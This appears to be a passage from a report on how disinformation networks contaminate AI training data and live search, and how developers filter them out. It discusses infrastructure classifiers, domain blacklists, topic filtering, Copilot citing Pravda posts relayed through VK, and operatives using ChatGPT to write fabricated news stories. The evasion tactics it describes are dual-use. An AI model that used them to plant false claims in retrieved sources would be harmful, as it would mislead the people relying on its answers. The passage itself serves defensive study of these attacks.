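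Evaluations on websites are less common than on social media. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, trained a classifier on domain registrations, security certificates and hosting. They tested it on labelled sites and then on newly found ones, where it discovered some disinformation sites. These features are available before a site has published anything, which is useful when a network keeps opening new sites. But the classifier judged each site separately and did not test whether several sites were acting together.

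### Excluding domains

Once investigators have identified a network, a developer can exclude its domains from search results or training data. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, used blacklists to exclude websites linked to Russian propaganda, many of them banned in the European Union, from the training data of a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strong anti-Western sentiment in the remaining Russian text.

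They therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by subject, based on which words tend to occur together. They deleted the groups with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. This doesn't require knowing every domain, but it can't distinguish propaganda from accurate reporting on the same subjects, so it could also remove an independent Russian journalist's account of the war. The model might then know less about these subjects in Russian and depend more on retrieved pages. The five benchmarks for the trained model cover grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge, so they don't show whether the filtering made it less likely to repeat propaganda.

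In live search, a network can get around a domain blocklist by moving its content to another site. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Blocking all of VK would also remove posts by millions of unconnected people. A narrower rule could block only the network's accounts, but someone would have to find them first.

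New domains cause a similar delay. If a network opens five sites a week and each takes four weeks to reach the blacklist, about 20 will be missing from the list at any time. Cutting the delay to two weeks would halve that number. Checking new sites for the network's usual servers or advertising accounts could catch them sooner, but might also block innocent sites that use the same services.

Excluding a network's pages also hides evidence of where a false claim came from. If a system has traced a false claim about the bridge to one network, it could keep that network's pages as evidence of the claim's origin without counting them as support. Banning the domain alone would not help if a reputable newspaper had repeated the claim, because the newspaper would then look like an independent source.

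### Separately written reports

Copy detection fails when members of a network write separate articles making the same false claim. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026) explains in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. Some legitimate outlets published the articles.

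Such articles may share no sentences, so comparing their wording may not reveal the coordination. Comparing names, dates and quotations also fails if the writer invents new details for each article. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, removing detected copies hardly changed how often models accepted false claims from coordinated sources that had not copied.

The articles add no evidence, even though they are worded differently. If an organizer has decided that two reporters will both say the Tarnholt bridge opened in 1921, whether or not it did, the second article provides no more evidence than a word-for-word copy of the first.

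Hosting and ownership records may not help either, because the outlets that publish such stories can be real, unrelated businesses. The link is between the authors. Seven reporters with almost 100 stories average about 14 each, so a search agent could look for the same unfamiliar names in several outlets and check whether the reporters have any record elsewhere. A model with only one or two of the articles in its context would be unlikely to notice the pattern.

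OpenAI could examine the operatives' activity because they had used its own product to write the stories, an advantage that search systems lack. If they had used an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI would not have had that activity to examine, and anyone investigating the finished articles would have had to check whether the reporters and events were real.
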